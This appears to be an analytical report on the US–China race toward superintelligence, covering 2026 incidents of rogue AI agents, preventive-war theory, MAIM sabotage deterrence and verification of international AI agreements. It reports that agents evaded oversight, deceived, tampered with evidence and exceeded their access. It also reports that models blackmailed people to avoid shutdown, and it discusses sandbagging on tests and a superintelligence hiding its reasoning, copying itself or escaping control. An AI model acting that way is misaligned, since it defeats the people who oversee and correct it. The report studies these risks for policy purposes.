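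This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce a known fault. It is weaker evidence about unknown faults, because both companies made these judgements after learning what to look for. Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough as the number of agents grows. If a company ran 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on one platform in August, and each did one task a day, together they would do about 11 million tasks a year. If one task in 10,000 led to a serious breach, there would be about 1,100 breaches a year, or about 11 if breaches were 100 times rarer.

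Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

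The July attack broadly fits this assessment, since the agents evaded supervision for days but did not stop OpenAI from shutting down their runs. OpenAI's monitoring was much faster on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. According to Mint, an alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours.

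METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. It is hard to say how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed.

### From today's agents to superintelligence

Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing the July attack as a "significant loss of control". OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days but then regained it. The race would end this way only if humans permanently lost control of powerful systems.

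Today's incidents show that training can produce agents that knowingly break rules, cooperate in doing so and tamper with evidence, even though their developers did not want this. They do not show that AI systems have lasting ambitions of their own. The evidence that models will resist shutdown is more artificial. In experiments that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic distinguishes such staged scenarios from real incidents but considers the failures they reveal early warning signs.

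Developers found these faults while they were still fixable and delayed their work to deal with them, but the methods they used might not work on a superintelligent system. Investigators learned what the July agents were doing largely by reading their reasoning, and a more capable system might hide its reasoning or not write it down. OpenAI could also switch its agents off. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to prevent this, since it could not achieve its goals if it were off, and that it might spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running.

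A race would give such a system another way to escape. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Most governments would probably distrust the offer, but one that expected its rival to win within months might accept it.

Some people close to the incidents expect the danger to grow quickly, though these are personal judgements. In September Dario Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An investigator of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

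Concern about power-seeking AI was widespread among researchers well before these incidents. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI experts. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of them saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, whether superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. The experts were predicting how AI would behave, not whether humans would lose control of it. On a loose definition, the agents that collected passwords for their group in July were already power-seeking.

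More than half of the experts also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. At ten times today's pace, technology would advance as much during a six-month safety test as it now does in five years.

### What would make this ending more or less likely

**A leader may be willing to give up its lead.** Five weeks after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents, its largest planned training run was still on hold. A delay of that length would use up a one-month lead. OpenAI wrote in a report, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

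METR's July investigation shows how useful outside scrutiny can be, and how much it depends on the company's goodwill. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model involved, and their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR acknowledges that it was wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. For its earlier assessment, it had let companies withdraw without the public finding out.

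A thorough investigation would require much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A secret government project probably wouldn't give outsiders that access, but it could appoint inspectors with security clearance and the power to stop a training run.

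**Sharing warning signs with rivals.** Anthropic found its own breaches within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, after missing them since April. OpenAI's admission therefore made a competitor safer. The United States and China would find it harder to share such failures, because describing one can reveal how capable a secret system is and might encourage the rival to speed up while the disclosing country makes repairs.

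Staying silent would also be dangerous, because if American agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Officials can also suspect rogue AI when there is none. After a series of outages at American companies and the aviation regulator in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible, although he was almost certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

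## Historical cases and whether the side falling behind would attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In the three-outcome argument, the side falling behind in the AI race launches one because it expects to lose the ability to resist. Governments faced a similar choice when their enemies were building their first nuclear weapons, and only some of them attacked.

### Why well-informed states might fight

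War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why they may still fail to settle. To avoid a war, the side that is weak now must promise its stronger rival a good deal in the future. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the weak side will want to break that promise once it has become strong. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the better chance of winning.

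Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year. A war costs each side 20 and settles who holds the territory from then on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20, or 120. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the full 100. Next year the declining state could expect to gain nothing from a war (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0), so the rising state would have no reason to give it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100, so the declining state attacks.

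Both states would do better under a treaty that gave the declining state 130 of the 200. The rising state would keep 70, compared with the 40 it can expect from a war. But the treaty would require the rising state to hand over 30 in the second year, when nobody can force it to.

Peace is easier to keep when the shift in power is smaller or war is costlier. If the declining state's chance of victory fell only to 60 per cent, it could still expect 40 next year, and waiting could be worth up to 140. If a war cost each side 60, fighting now would be worth only 80, less than the rising state could offer immediately. A nuclear war would cost far more than 60.

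In the AI race, the leader is the rising state. The laggard has a motive to attack if it expects to be much weaker later, even if it is not the stronger military power today.

### Three nuclear programmes

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union wanted them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. The US government did not attack. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was more time. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper for President Truman, considered a preventive war and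 rejected it.

The United States came closer to attacking China's programme. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet government about joint action, without success. State Department planners then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's government decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

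Israel made the opposite choice about Iraq, and on 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders believed that a nuclear-armed Iraq might try to destroy their country. The target was a single building that had not yet started operating, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to hit back hard. After the attack, however, Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed.

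Officials in all three cases faced an enemy that might soon have nuclear weapons. Israel attacked because it expected a threat to its survival, had a target it could destroy and had little reason to fear retaliation. The United States lacked at least one of these conditions each time.

The cases probably overstate the danger of an attack in the AI race, because none of the three target countries had nuclear weapons yet, whereas the United States and China both do. But a government that believed in an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps design better AI within weeks, might fear a much faster shift in power than anyone expected from China's first nuclear bomb in 1964.

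### Four variables applied to AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race for AGI could tempt states into war. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

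Leaders of the country falling behind face the most pressure to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect whichever country gets it first to keep them. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the country behind has time to catch up. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make it hard to win a great-power war decisively. If policymakers agree, preventive conflict should be unlikely.

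China may not see second place as a disaster. In his paper for the Perry World House collection, RAND analyst Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the United States build AGI first because they expect to put it to better use. They would then want to steal American research rather than destroy it. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence, and a government that shares this doubt will not attack to stop their development.

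**Effectiveness.** Osirak was one building, whereas several American companies develop frontier AI at many sites. Even a successful attack might not gain the attacker much time. At the pace of progress in chips and algorithms estimated earlier, destroying half of the leader's computing power would set it back about three months. Erasing a six-month lead would require destroying nearly three-quarters of that computing power. The delay would be longer if replacement chips were scarce.

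The risk of attacking depends on the method. A missile attack on American or Chinese territory could start a nuclear war, but malicious software might cause a few weeks' delay without anyone being sure who sent it. Mueller expects the two countries' nuclear arsenals to discourage large attacks on their AI industries. He thinks attacks below some uncertain threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response.

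The side falling behind has less reason to attack if it expects the winner to leave it alone. Israel's leaders did not expect Iraq to leave Israel alone. A believable promise not to exploit victory would reduce the lagging side's fear, but such a promise is hard to believe, for the reasons Powell gives.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to a passage that Clark quotes, a state would attack only if its leaders believed three things at once: that AGI would permanently leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that the attack would not escalate into a war that brought the same fate.

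They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state without it must act on a guess. The state with AGI might also have new means of attack, such as better hacking tools. If the laggard is close to catching up, the leader may therefore be more likely to attack, whereas the three-outcome argument treats the laggard as the likely attacker.

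These judgements come from reasoning about leaders' incentives and date from 2025. Since then, METR has found that progress at Anthropic is accelerating, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss superintelligence openly. If leaders now take the technology more seriously, the risk of an attack may have risen. Clark describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders need to know how powerful AI could become, but that belief could also lead them to attack.

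### Whether a faster race would be safer

Most of the arguments so far imply that rapid progress is dangerous, but Sarah Kreps, in her paper for the Perry World House collection, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how capable the other's systems are. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

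Kreps argues that a faster race would shorten this period if rivals could also follow each other's progress. AGI could then help governments avoid war by predicting, for example, how an adversary would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might escalate a crisis. Countries could run their own systems but test them with common methods, so that their forecasts became more alike. She accepts that such systems could make mistakes and that governments might trust them too much.

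Better forecasts could prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, but they would not solve Powell's problem. In the example above, both states know their exact chances of winning, and they fight anyway. With a perfect forecast, the laggard might conclude that it should attack now. Faster development also makes the shift in power more sudden, which leaves the two sides less time to adjust.

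Kreps's argument also depends on two assumptions. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so she thinks that not speeding up would mean decades of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, speeding up would shorten the uncertain period by much less. She also assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but a race gives companies and states more reason to hide these. Her argument therefore supports openness more strongly than it supports speed.

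RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avert a danger whose size and timing they do not know.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published their strategy in March 2025.

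Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try to stop any state that makes a bid for superintelligence, because that state would endanger all the others if it lost control of its AI and could dominate them if it kept control. They propose the following escalation ladder, in which a rival moves to a more extreme step if milder ones fail.

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and spies on their devices and buildings |
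| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights, secretly spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often, perhaps with the help of a blackmailed employee |
| Overt cyberattack | Deletes code, or disables data centres and the power plants that supply them |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants, for instance with missiles |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

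They think physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary, because cheaper methods should be enough. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a saboteur could make a model turn out worse than expected without leaving obvious evidence.

They also think a state could not protect its project well enough to ignore the threat. No existing defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and might bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool, and spies or hackers could still get in. The rival could also sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the builder valued.

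If each superpower understands this, neither should try to dominate the other through AI, because it would expect to lose its investment. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence needs no treaty and already exists between the AI superpowers. They think it could lead to a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

To keep the stalemate stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that neither side mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. It also recommends that states build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from groups that deterrence might not restrain. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is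 obeying the rules, could help each side distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots.

### Whether the threat would work

According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, one of MAIM's main claims is that superintelligence leads to world domination. If Fearon is right that a nuclear deterrent would survive, the side falling behind would have less reason to risk a war over a data centre. Even if superintelligence does lead to world domination, MAIM has other problems.

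Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates several objections that he first made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a response to critics, and the original strategy already contains replies to some of the objections.

Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a state should attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would help states draw a line, perhaps at AI that improves itself without human help. But progress towards that line may be gradual. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew quickly during 2026, but no share marks a natural moment for China to act. A precise line would also have a drawback.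 Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to a clear red line, whereas a vague one might make it keep its distance.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. IAPS also doubts that American companies' security could stop China from following their technical work.

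Even a spy with full access might misjudge what was happening, because insiders can misjudge it too. OpenAI's own managers took weeks to understand how seriously their agents were misbehaving in the summer of 2026. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a false alarm might lead one to attack.

**Dispersed and hidden computing.** Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters can answer that an attacker needs to disable only the project that threatens it, and that satellites can easily find large undeclared data centres. This answer holds as long as the most advanced training needs a few enormous sites. It weakens if a company can spread the work across many smaller ones, or if another site can continue it using stolen or copied model weights.

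A state may not believe that its rival would bomb the territory of a nuclear power. MAIM therefore depends heavily on cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which are more credible threats because they carry less risk. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to covert sabotage of AI, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran later expanded its nuclear programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed it.

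Retaliation in kind might not deter the side that is behind either. Because the United States has much more AI computing power than China, it would lose far more in an exchange of attacks that destroyed both countries' data centres. The exchange would also end a race that China was losing. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten something other than China's AI industry, and that would bring the two countries closer to general war.

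A state that gets superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to block any later attack. Mazarr argues that this gives a state a reason to get through the dangerous period before then as fast as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that building data centres and training models take long enough for the rival to intervene. But the rival might not have that time if a software discovery suddenly let existing data centres do much more.

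Sabotage could also create the danger that MAIM is supposed to prevent. An attack that corrupts a model's training data might weaken the model, but it might also introduce faults that the developers do not understand. They might then mistake the damage for an ordinary training problem and keep using the system. They might also make the opposite mistake and blame a foreign saboteur for a training run that failed on its own.

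The critics make a strong case that MAIM would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. The most important difference, which Mazarr identifies, is that MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. But the critics have not shown that states would refrain from sabotage. A superpower might try it even if the attempt made the situation less stable.

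### Data centres as targets

Iran reportedly attacked data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Neither Iran nor any Gulf state can compete at the frontier of AI, so this was not a preventive attack in a race to superintelligence. It fits Mueller's warning that AI facilities could come under attack in conflicts that start for other reasons.

The attack also does not show that a state would dare to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. A closer comparison may be Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, which Fearon mentions because Ukraine smuggled the weapons deep into Russia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though the targets included bombers that could carry them. But the two countries were already at war, while an attack on a data centre might start a war.

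Analysts now also discuss such attacks as an American option. Stokes included strikes on Chinese data centres in a 2026 report on what the United States could do. This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding that the country that is ahead might be the one to attack.

### Taiwan as a separate route to war

A war over Taiwan could interrupt or end the race even if neither superpower had planned to attack the other's AI. Mueller notes that once war began, either side might attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or weaken its economy and armed forces. The fighting could also stop production at Taiwan's chip factories.

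AI might make China more confident that an invasion would succeed. In the same collection, Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He adds that the United States could make them safer with the methods that protect nuclear forces.

The race could give China an extra motive to blockade Taiwan. Export controls already limit China's access to the best Taiwanese-made AI chips, so losing them would hurt its AI industry less than America's. On the estimates used earlier, if the leader's computing power stopped growing while its algorithms improved at the usual rate, its progress would slow to a little over 40 per cent of its previous pace. A blockade might therefore look like a way to slow the United States without attacking American soil.

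By invading Taiwan, China would risk war with the United States and the loss of much of its foreign trade, and American companies would still have the chips they already owned. AI alone may not be enough to make China accept those risks. It might matter more as an additional argument for leaders who already wanted to take the island.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. In the long run, this would reduce the damage a blockade could do. But while the United States was building the new factories, Chinese leaders might see that they were losing their chance to slow it down. This is a smaller version of the problem Powell describes.

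### When visibility leads to war

Research on preventive war helps explain why seeing a rival's progress can have such different effects. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a state's decision to build new weapons. If its rival can see that decision clearly, they argue, the threat of preventive war deters the state from going ahead. If the state can hide the programme, it may hope to finish before anyone notices. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop weapons programmes that Iraq was no longer running.

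Applied to AI, their argument suggests that the timing of what the laggard sees matters as much as the amount.

| What the laggard sees | What the laggard believes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's bid for superintelligence, early enough for the leader to stop | An attack would work and would be worth the risk, and the leader knows that it thinks so | Deterrence: the leader holds back |
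| The bid, when it is nearly complete | Defeat would be permanent, but an attack could still prevent it | War |
| The leader's progress, at any stage | The lead will not be decisive, the technology can be copied, or an attack would be worse than losing | No attack |
| Very little | The leader may be hiding a bid | No attack, or an attack on a false alarm |

Deterrence is harder to achieve with AI than with nuclear weapons because the leader must be able to show that it has stopped development, and this is harder to show with AI. A country can close a plutonium reactor, and outsiders can check that it is cold. But a country that stops AI development still has strong economic reasons to keep its data centres running, and the chips that serve customers can also train a secret model. A leader that had stopped might therefore fail to convince its rival.

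The third row best describes the present. Both superpowers can see much of each other's progress, and neither has openly attacked the other's AI programme, perhaps because they do not expect to lose permanently or because they consider an attack too dangerous. A government that is holding back because it doubts superintelligence could change its mind after one dramatic breakthrough, but one that fears nuclear retaliation would still have reason to hold back.

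### What a lasting balance would require

A stalemate maintained by threats of sabotage would not by itself end the race. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last for decades. They hope the superpowers would use the time to become more open and agree on checks, so that they could later develop more capable AI safely. Until then, each side would still want superintelligence and have to watch for a secret attempt by the other to build it.

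The race could end in a lasting balance only if both sides' nuclear forces survived and a small lead did not grow into a decisive one. Theft and imitation would help by keeping the two sides close together.

Mazarr proposes reaching such a balance through a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society and AI industry harder to damage, for example by spreading out data centres, protecting power grids and preparing to operate during a disruption. An attacker could then neither stop its rival's programme nor escape retaliation.

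*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

These proposals conflict with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable to deter either side from bidding for dominance, while Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them so that neither side gains by attacking. The better choice depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. If progress is gradual, protecting data centres removes a cause of war and still leaves the side that is behind time to respond. If one country could pull far ahead within months, protection would leave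 the other with no way to stop it short of a wider war. Mazarr expects gradual progress but accepts that a single, profound threshold could change leaders' calculations.

A stalemate that postponed superintelligence would also reduce the risk of losing control of it, for as long as the stalemate lasted. A balance between two countries that had both built superintelligence would not reduce that risk, because either country might lose control of its system.

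## Agreements and assurances that could end the race without a winner

A balance of threats, or of well-protected data centres, leaves each superpower free to keep pursuing superintelligence. In an agreement, each would give up some of that freedom in exchange for limits on its rival. Under a moratorium, nobody builds superintelligence. Under agreed limits, states and companies keep developing AI but stay below a ceiling on computing power or capability. In a joint project, the superpowers build superintelligence together and forbid anyone, including themselves, from building it separately.

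| Ending | Who holds power afterwards | How it could break down |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The superpowers keep roughly their present positions and control the body that enforces the ban | A secret project succeeds, a country outside the ban catches up, or a new government stops fearing the technology |
| Limits | The country with the most chips and the best products below the ceiling | Better algorithms let developers do more and more without crossing the ceiling |
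| Joint project | Whoever commands the finished system | One partner steals the model, the partners quarrel over its orders, or nobody can control it |

### Who would control what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has published a detailed draft of a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The two superpowers would keep their armed forces and today's AI products, and would gain a large say in what every other country may compute.

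The ban would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two superpowers stopped, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. They accept that under their plan the United States would lose its lead in AI, people would miss out on some useful AI, and there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse.

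The danger of superintelligence is not enough on its own to support that judgement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Scher and colleagues take as their starting point. It finds that the book argues far less fully that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe, or that governments must adopt one now, than it does that superintelligence is dangerous.

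Limits on computing power are also the main tool for enforcing a moratorium. They can be a separate way to end the race if governments let companies compete below the limit, and perhaps raise it as safety research advances. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

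A fixed limit on computing power weakens every year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 100 times the limit today would fit under it in just over four years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, that would take two years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but that would restrict more and more ordinary users. A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem, but it would rely on tests, and a model may do badly on them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

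A joint project looks easier to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. The precedents it cites include the European Coal and Steel Community, which covered industries vital to its members' security.

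The partners in a joint project would have to promise not to run a second project at home, which is as hard to verify as a moratorium. They would also need to agree on who may give the finished system orders. Requiring both governments to approve every important order would let either one block the system's use, but without that requirement, a few people at the controls might be able to take power from both. Scher and colleagues prefer a halt because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe. A joint project would relieve the pressure to hurry but would not solve that problem.

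### What inspectors would have to find

Verification usually starts with chips. AI also needs data and algorithms, but Harack and colleagues point out that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects.

Scher and colleagues' draft would regulate training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they take. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would start below the level that companies had already reached by 2025.

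The draft would also ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But 24 such groups working together could reach the upper threshold in a month. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers could split training between distant sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to worry about small sites as well as large ones.

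*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes the computing a country declares from the computing it might hide. Inspectors might verify an agreement in four steps.

1. **Find the chips.** Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. To find chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine supply records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.
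2. **Account for what known data centres do.** The chips that answer customers' questions can also train a new model. Inspectors could use security features that make chips log their own activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power use. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access.
3. **Check the declared work.** Inspectors would confirm that a model came from the run its developer described and that it has the properties the rules require. They might, for instance, repeat a random part of the run in a data centre that both countries trust.
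4. **Watch the research.** Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to discover violations.

The first step leaves little room for error. If the world has 10 million H100-class chips and inspectors find 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 chips could complete a training run at the upper threshold in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in 12 days. At a single site these chips might draw 150 megawatts, which would be hard to hide, but spread over a thousand buildings they would need only about 150 kilowatts in each.

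In the second step, a cheating government would try to make training look like ordinary customer use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this among the core difficulties of verification, along with better algorithms and training spread over many sites. Chips that can only run finished models would help, but engineers would have to develop them first.

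The fourth step is probably the weakest, because a better algorithm can begin as an idea in someone's head. AI has also made secret research easier. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If a halt left such models in use, a small secret team could use them as researchers.

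Experts differ on how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that with enough political will, many agreements could likely be verified even if governments need this very soon.

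Both could be right, because a government can have verification quickly if it accepts intrusive methods. Inspectors standing next to the chips need less new technology than a system that protects every secret. The 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly groups methods into those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about the hardware. It describes ways to evade all three.

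### What inspection gives away

Inspections that reassure a rival can also help it. Katzke and Futerman discuss the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that it endangers itself. If no arrangement allows both, the state may prefer an arms race.

An inspector checking compliance with an AI agreement might learn how a company trains its models or how an army uses them. A full register of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets. A government that feared sabotage might therefore refuse to say where its chips were, even if it had no secret project.

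In their paper for the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this problem is less severe for nuclear power. Nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visiting one learns little about the country's conventional military strength. AI has spread through civilian and military life, and its uses in each look much the same. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal more than states would accept. They therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

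Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which a rival could already see, and no economy can depend on a technology that does not exist yet. Governments could further limit what rivals learn by keeping the chips for military AI away from the sites where companies train frontier models. Katzke and Futerman also expect states to accept losing some secrets to avoid such a large danger.

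The disagreement is mainly about whether a project to build superintelligence would look different from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it might not look different if training can be spread over many sites or needs far less computing power. Their argument is also weaker now that companies build huge data centres to serve ordinary customers, because a satellite image of a large site cannot show which models are trained there.

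Governments can make a technology easier to inspect, sometimes without meaning to. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of long-range missiles and satellite launch rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed the two in much the same way. By the 1970s, their armed forces had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while their space programmes kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. These choices made the two easy to tell apart.

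Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would do something similar on purpose. Its members could require military AI to use distinct hardware, separate networks or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government customers or keep access to valuable markets. These rules would make AI weapons easier to recognise, but a civilian laboratory could follow all of them and still build superintelligence. A halt would need a different rule, such as allowing large training runs only at a few registered sites. Any other large cluster would then be suspicious, but the registered sites would be easier to attack.

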